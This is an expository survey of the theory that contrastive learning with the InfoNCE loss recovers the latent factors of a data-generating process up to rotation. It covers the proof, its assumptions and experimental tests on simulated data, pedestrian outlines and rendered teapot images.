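# Contrastive learning as inversion of the data-generating process, and what it implies for convergent representations

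## Contrastive learning and the problem of recovering hidden factors

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data to give similar outputs for related observations, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar outputs for unrelated ones. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that a network which minimises a common contrastive objective recovers the hidden variables behind its data, up to a rotation, if those variables meet certain statistical conditions. In their simulations, recovery often stayed nearly complete when they broke some of these conditions.

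The result bears on whether AI systems built and trained separately end up representing the world in the same way. If two networks each recover the same hidden variables up to a rotation, their representations also match each other up to a rotation, and they match because of the process that produced the data. Some researchers argue that large models are converging on a common representation of reality, or that the world has natural abstractions that many kinds of mind would find. They would like a result of this form to hold for real systems. Whether it does depends on what the theorem assumes and, before that, on what it means to recover a hidden variable.

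### Latent factors, the generative process and the encoder

Suppose a computer program draws a single teapot in an otherwise empty scene from seven numbers: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation and one for its colour. The program returns an image of 100 × 100 pixels in three colour channels, which consists of 30,000 numbers. The seven inputs are latent factors, hidden variables that help determine an observation, and z stands for a full set of their values. The program is the generative process g, and the image is x = g(z).

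A network that trains on these images receives only the pixels, not the seven numbers. It is an encoder f that turns each image x into a shorter list of numbers, the representation f(x). To compare this representation with the true factors, theorists study the recovery map h(z) = f(g(z)), which takes the factors z to an image and then to its representation. The recovery map is a tool for analysis, and training the network does not require knowing g or h.

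The theory requires different settings of the factors to produce different images. A plain white sphere would break this rule, since turning it doesn't change the image. When the rule holds, the image determines z, and so does any representation that loses no information. But such representations can still arrange that information differently. In a tangled representation, sliding the teapot to the right might shift the output in one direction when the teapot is red and another when it is blue. If the representation equals z up to a rotation, the same slide produces the same shift regardless of the teapot's color or starting position.

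### Positive pairs, negative samples and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive training needs pairs of related observations, called positive pairs. For still images, researchers usually make a pair by randomly transforming one picture twice, using crops, flips, blurs or colour distortions meant to preserve its meaning (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*). In video, neighbouring frames can serve as pairs. In the teapot example, an image x is paired with an image x̃ of the same teapot slightly moved, turned or recoloured. A negative sample is an image drawn independently of the pair.

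The standard objective, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the version that Zimmermann and colleagues analyse, the score of two observations a and b is s(a, b) = f(a)·f(b)/τ. For an observation x, its partner x̃ and M negative samples xᵢ⁻, the loss is

L(f) = E [ −log ( exp s(x, x̃) / ( exp s(x, x̃) + Σᵢ exp s(x, xᵢ⁻) ) ) ]

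where the sum runs over the M negatives and E denotes the average over random draws of pairs and negatives.

The encoder scales every output to a fixed length, usually one, so that all representations lie on a sphere. The dot product f(a)·f(b) is then the cosine of the angle between two representations, equal to 1 when they coincide and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in angle affect the scores, and a small τ magnifies them. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum converts the scores into probabilities over M + 1 candidates. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of the true partner. Its negative logarithm is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. The negatives rule out the trivial solution of mapping every image to one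 point. Such an encoder would make all related images agree, but it would give each candidate the same probability, 1/(M + 1), so its loss would be log(M + 1), about 5.5 with 256 negatives.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, for the optimal scores, exp s(x, x̃) is proportional to p(x̃ | x)/p(x̃), the ratio of how often x̃ appears as the partner of x to how often it appears overall. An encoder that reaches this optimum therefore arranges its outputs so that the angles between them reproduce the pairing statistics. The 2021 proof depends on this link between angles and probabilities.

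### Degrees of identifiability

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. They illustrate this with a biased coin, whose one parameter, the probability of heads, can be estimated from enough tosses. If a computer instead draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is zero or more, the results depend only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

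Learned representations can't be expected to match the true factors exactly, so theorists state which ambiguity remains. Three degrees of recovery matter here, from the loosest to the strictest.

| Factors recovered up to | Recovery map | Consequence for the teapot |
|---|---|---|
| An affine map | h(z) = Az + b, with A any invertible matrix | Each output is a fixed weighted sum of position, rotation and colour, plus a constant; distances between scenes may stretch |
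| A rotation or reflection | h(z) = Az, with A orthogonal | Outputs still mix the factors, but all distances and angles are correct |
| Relabelling and sign flips | h reorders the factors and reverses some of them | Each output tracks one factor; only the order and direction are unknown |

No method can do better than the last row without outside information. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that there is no reasonable way to decide whether horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. The looser degrees are often good enough. For example, a linear readout can undo an affine map, so it can still predict the teapot's colour from the representation. The strictest degree is needed only to identify a single output as "colour". Zimmermann and colleagues prove a result at each level, under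 different assumptions.

### Why observations alone are not enough

Statisticians had worked on this problem for decades as independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover independent hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones that each pick up several speakers. If the mixing is linear and the sources do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ICA recovers the sources except for their order, sign and scale. ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian, because a round Gaussian distribution stays the same under any rotation, so the original sources cannot be distinguished from rotated versions of them.

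The problem is much worse when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and again in a 1999 journal article, that if the mixing function may take any form, infinitely many solutions always exist. For example, suppose the teapot's position is spread evenly over a disc. Rotate each position about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, as if stirring the disc. The stirred positions are also spread evenly. A program that took these positions, undid the stirring and then drew the teapot would produce exactly the same collection of images, so we cannot tell from the images which set of coordinates is the real one.

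Requiring the factors to be independent is not enough to recover them. A construction by the French statistician Georges Darmois takes two observed quantities and replaces the second with its percentile among all cases that share the same value of the first. These percentiles are spread evenly whatever the value of the first quantity, so the new quantity is independent of it. But the choice of the first quantity was arbitrary, so *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd result that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as a hidden source. In an image, this could be the brightness of a single pixel. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes a similar argument for modern machine learning, that even infinite data cannot determine which of two generative processes is correct if their factors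 are scrambled versions of each other. The theorem it discusses covers arbitrary data sets, so it does not rule out that real processes have structure a suitable method could exploit.

Extra information can resolve this ambiguity. In the disc example, suppose the images are successive frames of a video, and the teapot moves a short random distance between frames, equally likely in every direction. In the true coordinates, these steps form a round cloud. Stirring shears the cloud into an ellipse, so anyone who knows the cloud should be round can reject the stirred coordinates.

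Arguments of this general kind revived nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Sprekeler and co-authors with what was probably the first proof for general nonlinear mixing, in 2014, which required each source to have a different pattern of correlation over time. Hyvärinen and Morioka followed with proofs for sources whose statistics change from one stretch of time to the next, in 2016, and for sources that depend on their own past, in 2017. Later work replaced time with any observed variable that shifts the sources' distributions suitably, such as patient identity in a medical study. In each case the sources must be independent of one another across many time lags or segments, and these added constraints exclude the spurious solutions. Another group of proofs, which von Kügelgen and colleagues survey, relies on a second view of each observation in which the factors have changed slightly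 or only some have changed. A positive pair supplies such a second view, and several of the ICA methods already trained networks to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones.

### Agreement between models and recovery of the truth

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two easily confused meanings of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that training a model again yields the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent factors of the process that generated the data.

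Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved agreement with very few assumptions about the data. Their result covers models that score each candidate answer y by a dot product f(x)·w(y), where w(y) is a learned vector for that answer, and then convert the scores into probabilities by the same exponentiate-and-divide step as InfoNCE. Suppose that two such models, the second marked with a prime, assign identical probabilities. In the ratio between the probabilities of two answers a and b the normalising sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

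(w(a) − w(b))·f(x) = (w′(a) − w′(b))·f′(x).

Each pair of answers yields one linear equation. With as many independent equations as the representation has dimensions, one can solve for f′(x) and get f′(x) = Af(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input. The requirement for enough distinct answers is mild. For example, a classifier with a 64-dimensional representation needs at least 65 classes. The family includes contrastive predictive coding and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

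Exact agreement holds only in the limit of perfect training, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close ordinary models come to it. They found that contrastive networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, became more linearly similar during training. Similarity was also higher with more data and wider networks. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final layers, to which the theorem applies, correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did.

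This argument does not involve latent factors. Two models could agree perfectly while both left out the teapot's colour, if nothing in the training task depended on colour. Agreement therefore does not imply recovery, although recovery up to a rotation does imply agreement up to a rotation. Recovery, the stronger claim, also requires assumptions about the generative process, and Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can check the one in the 2021 theorem without access to the true factors. The proof of agreement, for its part, assumes that the models make identical predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Nielsen and co-authors in which a small difference between two models' predictions, on the usual measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), does not guarantee similar representations.

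### Explanations of contrastive learning before 2021

By 2021 contrastive methods worked very well on images and speech, but theorists disagreed about why. The oldest explanation was based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Van den Oord and colleagues had shown that the mutual information between the two sides of a pair is at least log N minus the InfoNCE loss, where N is the number of candidates. Lowering the loss therefore raises this lower bound.

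The point about arrangement made above is a problem for this account, because reversibly scrambling a representation leaves its mutual information unchanged. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) based an experiment on this fact in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They trained encoders on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, using networks that are invertible by design and so preserve all the information whatever their weights. Training still improved the accuracy of a linear digit classifier on the representation. They then trained an invertible encoder to make classification hard, and the classifier did worse than the roughly 85% it reached on raw pixels. Mutual information was at its maximum in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual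 Information Estimation*, modified InfoNCE so that it estimates mutual information accurately, and found that the representations were no more useful.

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assumed instead that both members of a positive pair come from one latent class, such as "dog". They proved that a low contrastive loss then guarantees good average performance at telling such classes apart. Their analysis also implies that too many negatives can be harmful, since some will belong to the same class as the anchor x. This seemed to conflict with practice, where successful systems used as many as 65,536 negatives, although Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge later evidence that the usual way of sampling negatives does cause problems. The guarantee also doesn't cover continuous factors such as position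 and angle.

The account closest to the 2021 theorem is that of Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They proved that as the number of negatives M grows without limit, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(x̃) ] + E[ log E[ exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ ) ] ].

The left-hand term rewards alignment, meaning that positive partners lie close together, and the right-hand term rewards uniformity, meaning that representations spread evenly over the sphere. In their experiments, both properties correlated with performance on later tasks, and optimising the two directly worked about as well as contrastive training or better.

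Neither property refers to the factors behind the data. A representation can be uniform even if it distorts the layout of those factors. For example, points spread evenly over a sphere stay evenly spread when each is rotated about the sphere's axis by an angle that depends on its latitude. Wang and Isola did not examine how the encoder that best balances the two terms relates to z. In nonlinear ICA, Hyvärinen and co-authors had already proved that a contrastive method recovers the true sources up to an affine map, but their proof was for a binary classifier built for that purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues set out to prove recovery for InfoNCE, the loss that practitioners were already using, starting from Wang and Isola's limit.

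## The theorem, its proof and what each assumption does

In Theorem 2, the main result of Zimmermann and colleagues, a full set of latent factors z is a point on the unit sphere in N dimensions. The theorem has six conditions.

- The marginal distribution is uniform, so every point on the sphere is equally likely.
- The partner z̃ of a point z follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped density on the sphere proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The density peaks at z and falls off equally in every direction, faster for larger κ.
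- The generative process g is injective, meaning that different factors always produce different observations.
- The encoder f is differentiable, has outputs on a sphere of the same dimension, and is flexible enough to undo g.
- The number of negative samples M grows without limit while the temperature τ stays fixed.
- The encoder attains the exact minimum of the InfoNCE loss.

Under these conditions the recovery map is h(z) = rAz, where A is an orthogonal matrix and r is a positive constant. The representation is therefore the vector of true factors, rotated or reflected and scaled by r.

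### Many negatives turn the loss into a cross-entropy

The proof starts from Wang and Isola's limit and rewrites it in terms of the factors: since x = g(z), each dot product f(x)·f(x̃) equals h(z)·h(z̃). The uniformity term then contains the average of exp( h(z)·h(z⁻)/τ ) over negative samples z⁻, which follow the marginal distribution. Because that distribution is uniform, the average equals an ordinary integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's surface area. Write C_h(z) for the integral and define

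q_h(z̃ | z) = exp( h(z)·h(z̃)/τ ) / C_h(z).

Dividing by C_h(z) makes q_h a probability density, the pair distribution that the encoder implies, in which high-scoring partners are likely. Up to a constant, the limit is the average of −log q_h(z̃ | z) over true pairs, which is the cross-entropy between the true pair distribution p and q_h.

The cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q_h to p. The encoder affects only the divergence, which is zero if q_h equals p and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore means fitting the implied pair distribution to the true one.

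### Matching the distributions preserves dot products

At least one recovery map fits perfectly. If h(z) = √(τκ) z, then h(z)·h(z̃)/τ is κ z·z̃, and q_h is exactly the von Mises-Fisher density. The lowest possible loss is therefore attainable, and any other encoder that attains it must also satisfy q_h = p:

exp( h(z)·h(z̃)/τ ) / C_h(z) = exp( κ z·z̃ ) / C_p,

where C_p is the normalising constant of the true density. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

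h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ + τ log( C_h(z)/C_p ).

To remove the last term, set z̃ = z. On the right, z·z is 1. On the left, h(z)·h(z) is the squared length of the output, which the paper takes to be τκ. The logarithm must then be zero for every z, which leaves

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃.

The paper's Proposition 1 omits the temperature from this equation, which is correct only when τ = 1. The theorem still holds, because a constant factor only changes the scale r. The omission matters when setting up such a system, though, since with the usual outputs of length one, an exact match requires τκ = 1. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition by keeping the temperature throughout. A temperature of 0.5 suits pairs with κ = 2, and 0.1 suits much tighter pairs with κ = 10. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest letting the network learn the output length as its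 last operation.

### An example on the circle

With N = 2, the sphere is a circle and a single angle describes z, such as the teapot's hue on a colour wheel. If κ = 2, τ = 0.5 and outputs have length one, an encoder that reproduces the angles implies the true density, exp(2 cos θ), for partners separated by an angle θ. By contrast, an encoder that doubles every angle moves partners from 60 degrees apart to 120 degrees apart.

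| Angle between partners | True relative density | Relative density implied by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 60° | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 180° | 0.14 | 7.39 |

Both encoders spread their outputs evenly around the circle, so the normalising constants are equal and the columns can be compared directly. The doubling encoder implies far too few partners at 60 and 90 degrees. It also sends opposite hues to the same point, so it implies they are paired as often as identical ones. Its loss exceeds the minimum by about 0.79. Wang and Isola's uniformity term is the same for both encoders, so the whole difference in loss comes from alignment. The average cosine between partners' outputs falls from 0.70 to 0.30 with the doubling encoder.

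One-to-one distortions fail too. Suppose an encoder stretches half of the circle by a factor of 1.5 and squeezes the other half by a factor of 0.5. In the data, a partner 30 degrees away is 0.76 times as likely as one at the same angle, everywhere on the circle. The encoder implies a ratio of 0.56 in the stretched half and 0.93 in the squeezed half, and no single temperature can correct both.

### Preserving dot products forces a rotation

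The remaining step is geometric. The Mazur–Ulam theorem shows that a distance-preserving map from one normed space onto another must be affine. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a counterpart for maps between spheres that preserve dot products.

A short proof uses N perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_N, which lie on the sphere. Since h multiplies dot products by r² = τκ, the images of these vectors have length r and are still perpendicular, so they can serve as axes for the output space. The coordinate of h(z) along the image of eᵢ is h(z)·h(eᵢ)/r, which equals r z·eᵢ. The coordinates of h(z) in the new axes are therefore r times the coordinates of z in the old ones, which means that h(z) = rAz.

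The paper instead differentiates the dot-product equation with respect to z and then z̃, and concludes that the matrix of derivatives of h is orthogonal and the same everywhere. This is a little loose because the equation holds only on the sphere, so one can differentiate it only along the surface. The argument from perpendicular vectors reaches the same conclusion without derivatives.

### Boxes, distances and individual factors

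A sphere doesn't suit the teapot's factors. The squares of a point's coordinates on the sphere must add up to one, so each coordinate limits the others, whereas the teapot can be far to the left whatever its height or colour. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore prove a second family of results for convex bodies, such as a box with one dimension per factor. A convex body is a solid region that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

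Here the pair distribution is proportional to exp(−δ(z, z̃)), where δ is a distance derived from a norm, or an increasing function of such a distance. For example, squared Euclidean distance gives a normal distribution truncated at the boundary of the latent space. The score of two observations in the loss correspondingly becomes −δ(f(a), f(b))/τ, and the outputs no longer have a fixed length. Theorem 5 states that h is an invertible affine map if the marginal is uniform, g is injective and differentiable, the loss uses the same δ as the data, and a differentiable encoder minimises the loss with unlimited negatives.

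The proof has the same steps as on the sphere. The loss becomes a cross-entropy, and matching the distributions shows that h preserves δ up to a constant factor. The normalising constants cancel more easily here because the distance from a point to itself is zero before and after encoding. The last step uses a 1972 theorem by Piotr Mankiewicz that every distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another is affine.

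Preserving a particular distance can restrict h much further. Theorem 6 covers the Lᵖ distances, which add up the p-th powers of the absolute differences in each factor and take the p-th root. For any p of at least 1 other than 2, h can only reorder the factors, flip their signs and rescale them, so each output depends on only one factor.

Two moves of the same Euclidean length illustrate why. The teapot either slides one unit to the right, or slides 0.71 units to the right and rises 0.71 units. With p = 1 the lengths of these moves are 1 and 1.41, so the single-factor move is more likely, with a relative density of 0.37 against 0.24. With p = 3 the diagonal move is more likely. In both cases the pairing statistics identify the true axes, and an encoder that rotated them would imply the wrong frequencies. With p = 2 both moves have length 1. The density is then the same in every direction,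 and rotating all the outputs leaves every score, and so the loss, unchanged. Gaussian sources cause the same problem for ICA. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, note that recovering individual factors is provably impossible in this case. Restricting the encoder's outputs to a box of the right shape can avoid the problem, because most rotations would move the box's corners outside it.

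### What each assumption contributes

Injectivity makes the minimum attainable. If two settings of the factors produced the same image, h would have to send both to one point, but matching the distributions requires h to keep them apart. When Zimmermann and colleagues rendered a data set, they chose a teapot partly because it has no rotational symmetry, and they gave the object, the spotlight and the ground different colour saturations so the object would always stand out. Ordinary photographs are not controlled in this way. For example, a photograph of a mug doesn't show what is printed on the far side, so no encoder can recover the print from that photograph alone.

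Because the marginal is uniform, the average over negatives becomes the normalising constant C_h(z). If some factor values are more common than others, as upright orientations surely are for teapots, the same algebra gives an implied pair density proportional to p(z̃) exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), which is weighted by the marginal. Plain InfoNCE then fits correctly only if true partners are also more common in the crowded regions, to the same degree. Matthes and colleagues remove this restriction by adding a learned function of the partner to the score, which compensates for the uneven marginal at the optimum. For distance-based losses, they show that the factors can be recovered up to an affine transformation even when the marginal is non-uniform, the factors depend on one another, and the latent region is connected but not convex.

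The results still depend on knowing the form of the pair distribution, which "Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process" calls a strong restriction. Equal densities imply equal dot products because the logarithm of the true density is κ z·z̃ and the score is also a dot product. If the two have different forms, there may be no encoder for which q_h equals p. The minimum is then only the closest available fit, and the theorem does not determine its geometry. The von Mises-Fisher distribution also has the same spread in every direction and around every point, whereas ordinary image augmentations recolour a picture drastically, shift its contents moderately and never turn an object round to show its back.

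That last example also violates full support, which is part of the von Mises-Fisher assumption. The density is positive everywhere on the sphere, so a partner can fall in any region, however rarely. The dot-product equation holds for all pairs of points because of this property. If partners always share the same colour, matching the distributions does not directly constrain the outputs for teapots of different colours. Zaliaduonis and colleagues state this requirement separately as a "diversity condition", under which the pairing process must be able to reach every region with positive probability in the data from almost every starting point. They observe that real augmentation pipelines rarely meet it.

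Two other assumptions can be relaxed. Zimmermann's proof needs infinitely many negatives to obtain the cross-entropy, but Matthes and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the global optimum has the required form for any number of negatives, even one. This follows because optimal scores reproduce the ratio p(x̃ | x)/p(x̃), as van den Oord and colleagues had found. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved in 2026 that the encoder need not be differentiable either. It must still be flexible enough to represent an inverse of g, since otherwise it cannot reach the minimum.

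The theorem also takes the latent space as given. It assumes a sphere because practitioners normalise their encoders' outputs, but that gives no reason to think that the factors behind photographs lie on one. Minimising the loss does not reveal the number of factors either, since the proof assumes N latent dimensions and N output dimensions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) tested what happens when the two numbers differ. They used a related method, LeJEPA, which pulls partners together while keeping the overall distribution of outputs close to Gaussian. With eight true factors and fewer than eight outputs, the encoder preserved about as many factors as it had outputs and recovered the rest poorly. With more than eight outputs, recovery levelled off, and the true number could be read from the spread of the outputs. The number of factors may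 therefore be measurable in favourable cases. The shape of their distribution is harder to determine, and Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone cannot settle whether real latent factors are Gaussian, as their theorem requires.

### Global minima and trained networks

The results above apply to encoders at the exact global minimum of the loss, averaged over unlimited data. Training stops short of that minimum, and a nearly minimal loss does not always mean a nearly correct representation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that score answers by dot products, the family in which Roeder and colleagues had proved exact agreement. They built pairs of models by shuffling the answer vectors and moving the inputs' representations along with them. Both models give the highest probability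 to the same answer for every input, but no linear map relates their representations. As the answer vectors grow longer, each model puts nearly all its probability on that answer, and the divergence between the two models shrinks towards zero while their representations stay as different as before. Such models can also come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss on labelled data. In a similar construction in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), with eight answers and two dimensions, the divergence is only about 0.002, although the two sets of answer vectors are not linearly related.

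These constructions do not carry over directly to Theorem 2, where κ and τ fix the length of the outputs and the pair density never reaches zero. But the density can become extremely small. At the point opposite z, it is exp(−2κ) times its peak, or about 2% when κ = 2 and two billionths when κ = 10. At κ = 10, pairs are so close together that the loss hardly depends on whether an encoder places two distant points 120 or 180 degrees apart. An encoder whose loss is slightly above the minimum could therefore still have a large error in its global layout.

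Klindt and colleagues proved a more reassuring result for LeJEPA, that its recovery error shrinks steadily as training approaches the optimum. If the outputs have the right covariance and the loss exceeds its minimum by a small amount d, the mean squared error is at most about d/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between partners. The bound does not cover how much data or training it takes to make d small.

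InfoNCE also fell short in their simulations, which used Gaussian factors and an encoder architecture matched to the generative process, so that limited flexibility could not explain a failure. With 16 factors, a linear readout of the InfoNCE representation explained 99.99% of the variance in the true factors. With 64 factors it explained 65%, less than the 74% explained by a linear readout of the raw observations. LeJEPA stayed above 99.9% in both cases. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's drop to the similarity function in their version, whose width they kept fixed as the number of factors grew.

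## Experiments with known factors, and what happens when assumptions fail

Researchers need data with known true factors to test how much of the theorem holds in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues used simulated vectors, outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, and rendered images of a teapot.

### Simulated data with ten factors

The simulations drew ten factors at random and passed them through g, a small invertible network with random weights. The encoder trained on the outputs for 300,000 steps and was scored by R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). R² is the share of variance in the true factors that a linear regression on the representation explains, so it stays high under any affine map. MCC matches each factor to a single output and averages the correlations, so mixing the factors lowers it. For comparison, the raw observations had an R² of about 67%, and an encoder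 trained directly on the true factors reached 99.7%.

With every assumption met, contrastive training reached an R² of 99.42%. Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the assumptions by drawing partners from normal or Laplace distributions (the Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails), placing the factors in a box while leaving the encoder's outputs unbounded, and replacing the uniform marginal with a normal or Laplace one. R² stayed between 98.1% and 99.9%. According to the survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a contrastive objective in theory "identifies only the generative model it was built for", but affine recovery in these simulations depended much less on meeting the assumptions.

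Recovery of individual factors was less so. In the settings below, the true factors always filled a box uniformly.

| Encoder outputs | Pairs in the data | Pairs the loss assumes | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Laplace | Laplace | 98.6% |
| Box | Laplace | Normal | 99.8% |
| Unbounded | Laplace | Laplace | 98.6% |
| Unbounded | Laplace | Normal | 59.7% |
| Unbounded | Normal | Normal | 58.3% |
| Unbounded | Normal | Generalised normal, p = 3 | 43.8% |

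Either a box-shaped output or a suitable, correctly assumed pair distribution was enough to find the true axes. The last three settings had neither, since a normal distribution in the data or the loss leaves the axes undetermined. The lowest score is below that of the raw observations, which scored 46.6%. Yet R² in those three settings was at least 99.6%, so the encoders had kept the information but mixed the factors together.

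One violation did destroy affine recovery: when Zimmermann and colleagues gradually concentrated the marginal around a single point, R² fell sharply once the marginal was tighter than the pair distribution. If every teapot stands within a centimetre of the centre of the scene, while partners typically move by ten centimetres, a partner's position gives almost no clue to which teapot it belongs to, and the encoder can't distinguish positive pairs from negative ones.

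### Pedestrian outlines and rendered teapots

The KITTI Masks video data consist of pedestrians' outlines, and the factors are each outline's position and size. Neighbouring frames form the pairs. Between frames, most factors barely change while a few change a lot, so a Laplace distribution fits the changes better than a normal one. Losses based on a Laplace distribution reached an MCC of 74% to 81%, compared with 58% to 68% for losses based on a normal distribution.

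The most realistic test used 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of a teapot made for the paper. Ten factors determine each image: the teapot's position and rotation (three each), the colours of the teapot, the ground and a spotlight, and the spotlight's position. All ten are sampled uniformly from a box. To form a pair, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the second image's factors from a chosen distribution and used the image in the set with the nearest values. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the scores below are for held-out images.

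| Source of pairs | Encoder outputs | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, as assumed | Box | 96.73% | 98.31% |
| Laplace distribution, loss assumes normal | Box | 96.87% | 98.38% |
| Normal distribution, as assumed | Unbounded | 96.43% | 54.94% |
| Normal distribution | Sphere | 65.74% | 42.44% |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | 45.51% | 46.34% |

Supervised training on the true factors reached an R² of 98.67%. Contrastive learning came within two points of that without labels when its assumptions matched the data. This is strong evidence that the theory applies to images as well as simulated vectors.

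The two bottom rows are closer to ordinary practice, and recovery is much worse. Normalising the outputs to a sphere, as most contrastive systems do, lowered R² by 31 points. A sphere in ten dimensions is a nine-dimensional surface, so it cannot represent ten independent factors without distortion. Replacing the sampled partners with standard augmentations lowered R² by another 20 points. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute both drops to mismatches between the encoder or the loss and the data. Yet they write in the abstract that the findings hold "even if these assumptions are severely violated". Their evidence supports this claim for the shape of the pair distribution and for moderately uneven marginals, but not for the combination of spherical outputs and augmented images that practitioners commonly use.

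### Augmentations and the factors they leave alone

The augmentations in the last row were random crops, which covered 8% to 100% of the picture and were then enlarged to full size, and random colour changes, including conversion to grey. A small crop greatly changes where the teapot appears and how large it looks, and colour distortion changes its hue, but neither rotates it in space. Partners therefore differ greatly in some factors and not at all in others, whereas the theorem assumes an equal spread across factors.

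Augmentation can also produce images that g cannot. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that colour distortion creates a wide range of colour combinations, while the renderer can vary only the hue of each item. No latent z̃ generates such an image, so the theorem does not apply to it.

An average R² of 45.51% could mean that the encoder half-recovered every factor, or that it recovered some and discarded others. A theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues favours the second explanation. They divide z into content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. Their encoder minimises the distance between partners while maximising the entropy of its outputs, which is the objective that InfoNCE approaches with many negatives. They prove that, at the optimum, the encoder recovers only the content block.

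The argument has two steps. First, an encoder that depends only on content gives both partners the same output, whereas any dependence on style would make the outputs differ for some pairs. Second, among encoders that ignore style, those that keep all the content can spread their outputs most evenly. The proof requires that the number of content factors is known and that each style factor has a nonzero chance of changing, but the factors may depend on one another. The guarantee is also weaker than recovery up to an affine map, because the outputs equal the content up to an arbitrary invertible function, which may bend and mix the content factors.

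In a simulation with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear readout recovered content with an R² of 1.00 and style with an R² of 0.07. When style depended on content, the R² for style rose to 0.80, presumably because content then predicted much of the style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also extended 3DIdent to seven object classes, including a hare and a dragon, and trained encoders with different augmentations. The table gives classification accuracy for the object's class and R² for the other factors.

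| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With small crops alone, the encoder recovered the background's hue perfectly and nothing else. It predicted the object's class no better than chance among seven classes. Crops of the same picture share a background, so hue was enough to match them. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the encoder learned the object's class instead. The choice of augmentations largely determined which factors the representation contained. The division between content and style is imperfect in practice, however, since object position could still be partly decoded after cropping.

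### Factors that vary by different amounts

Real augmentations rarely divide factors so neatly. Blurring, for example, changes sharpness moderately. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, therefore gave each factor its own degree of variation. In their model the density of a partner z̃ is proportional to

exp( −Σᵢ Λᵢ (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)² ),

where Λᵢ is a positive number for factor i. A large Λᵢ means that the factor barely changes within a pair. If all the Λᵢ are equal, the formula reduces to the von Mises-Fisher distribution of the 2021 theorem.

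Rusak and colleagues' loss, AnInfoNCE (for anisotropic InfoNCE), scores two observations by the same weighted distance between their representations, and learns the weights during training. They proved that when this loss is minimized, the recovery map is orthogonal and mixes only factors with equal Λᵢ. So if every factor has a different Λᵢ, the encoder separates all of them. The proof still assumes a spherical latent space and a uniform marginal.

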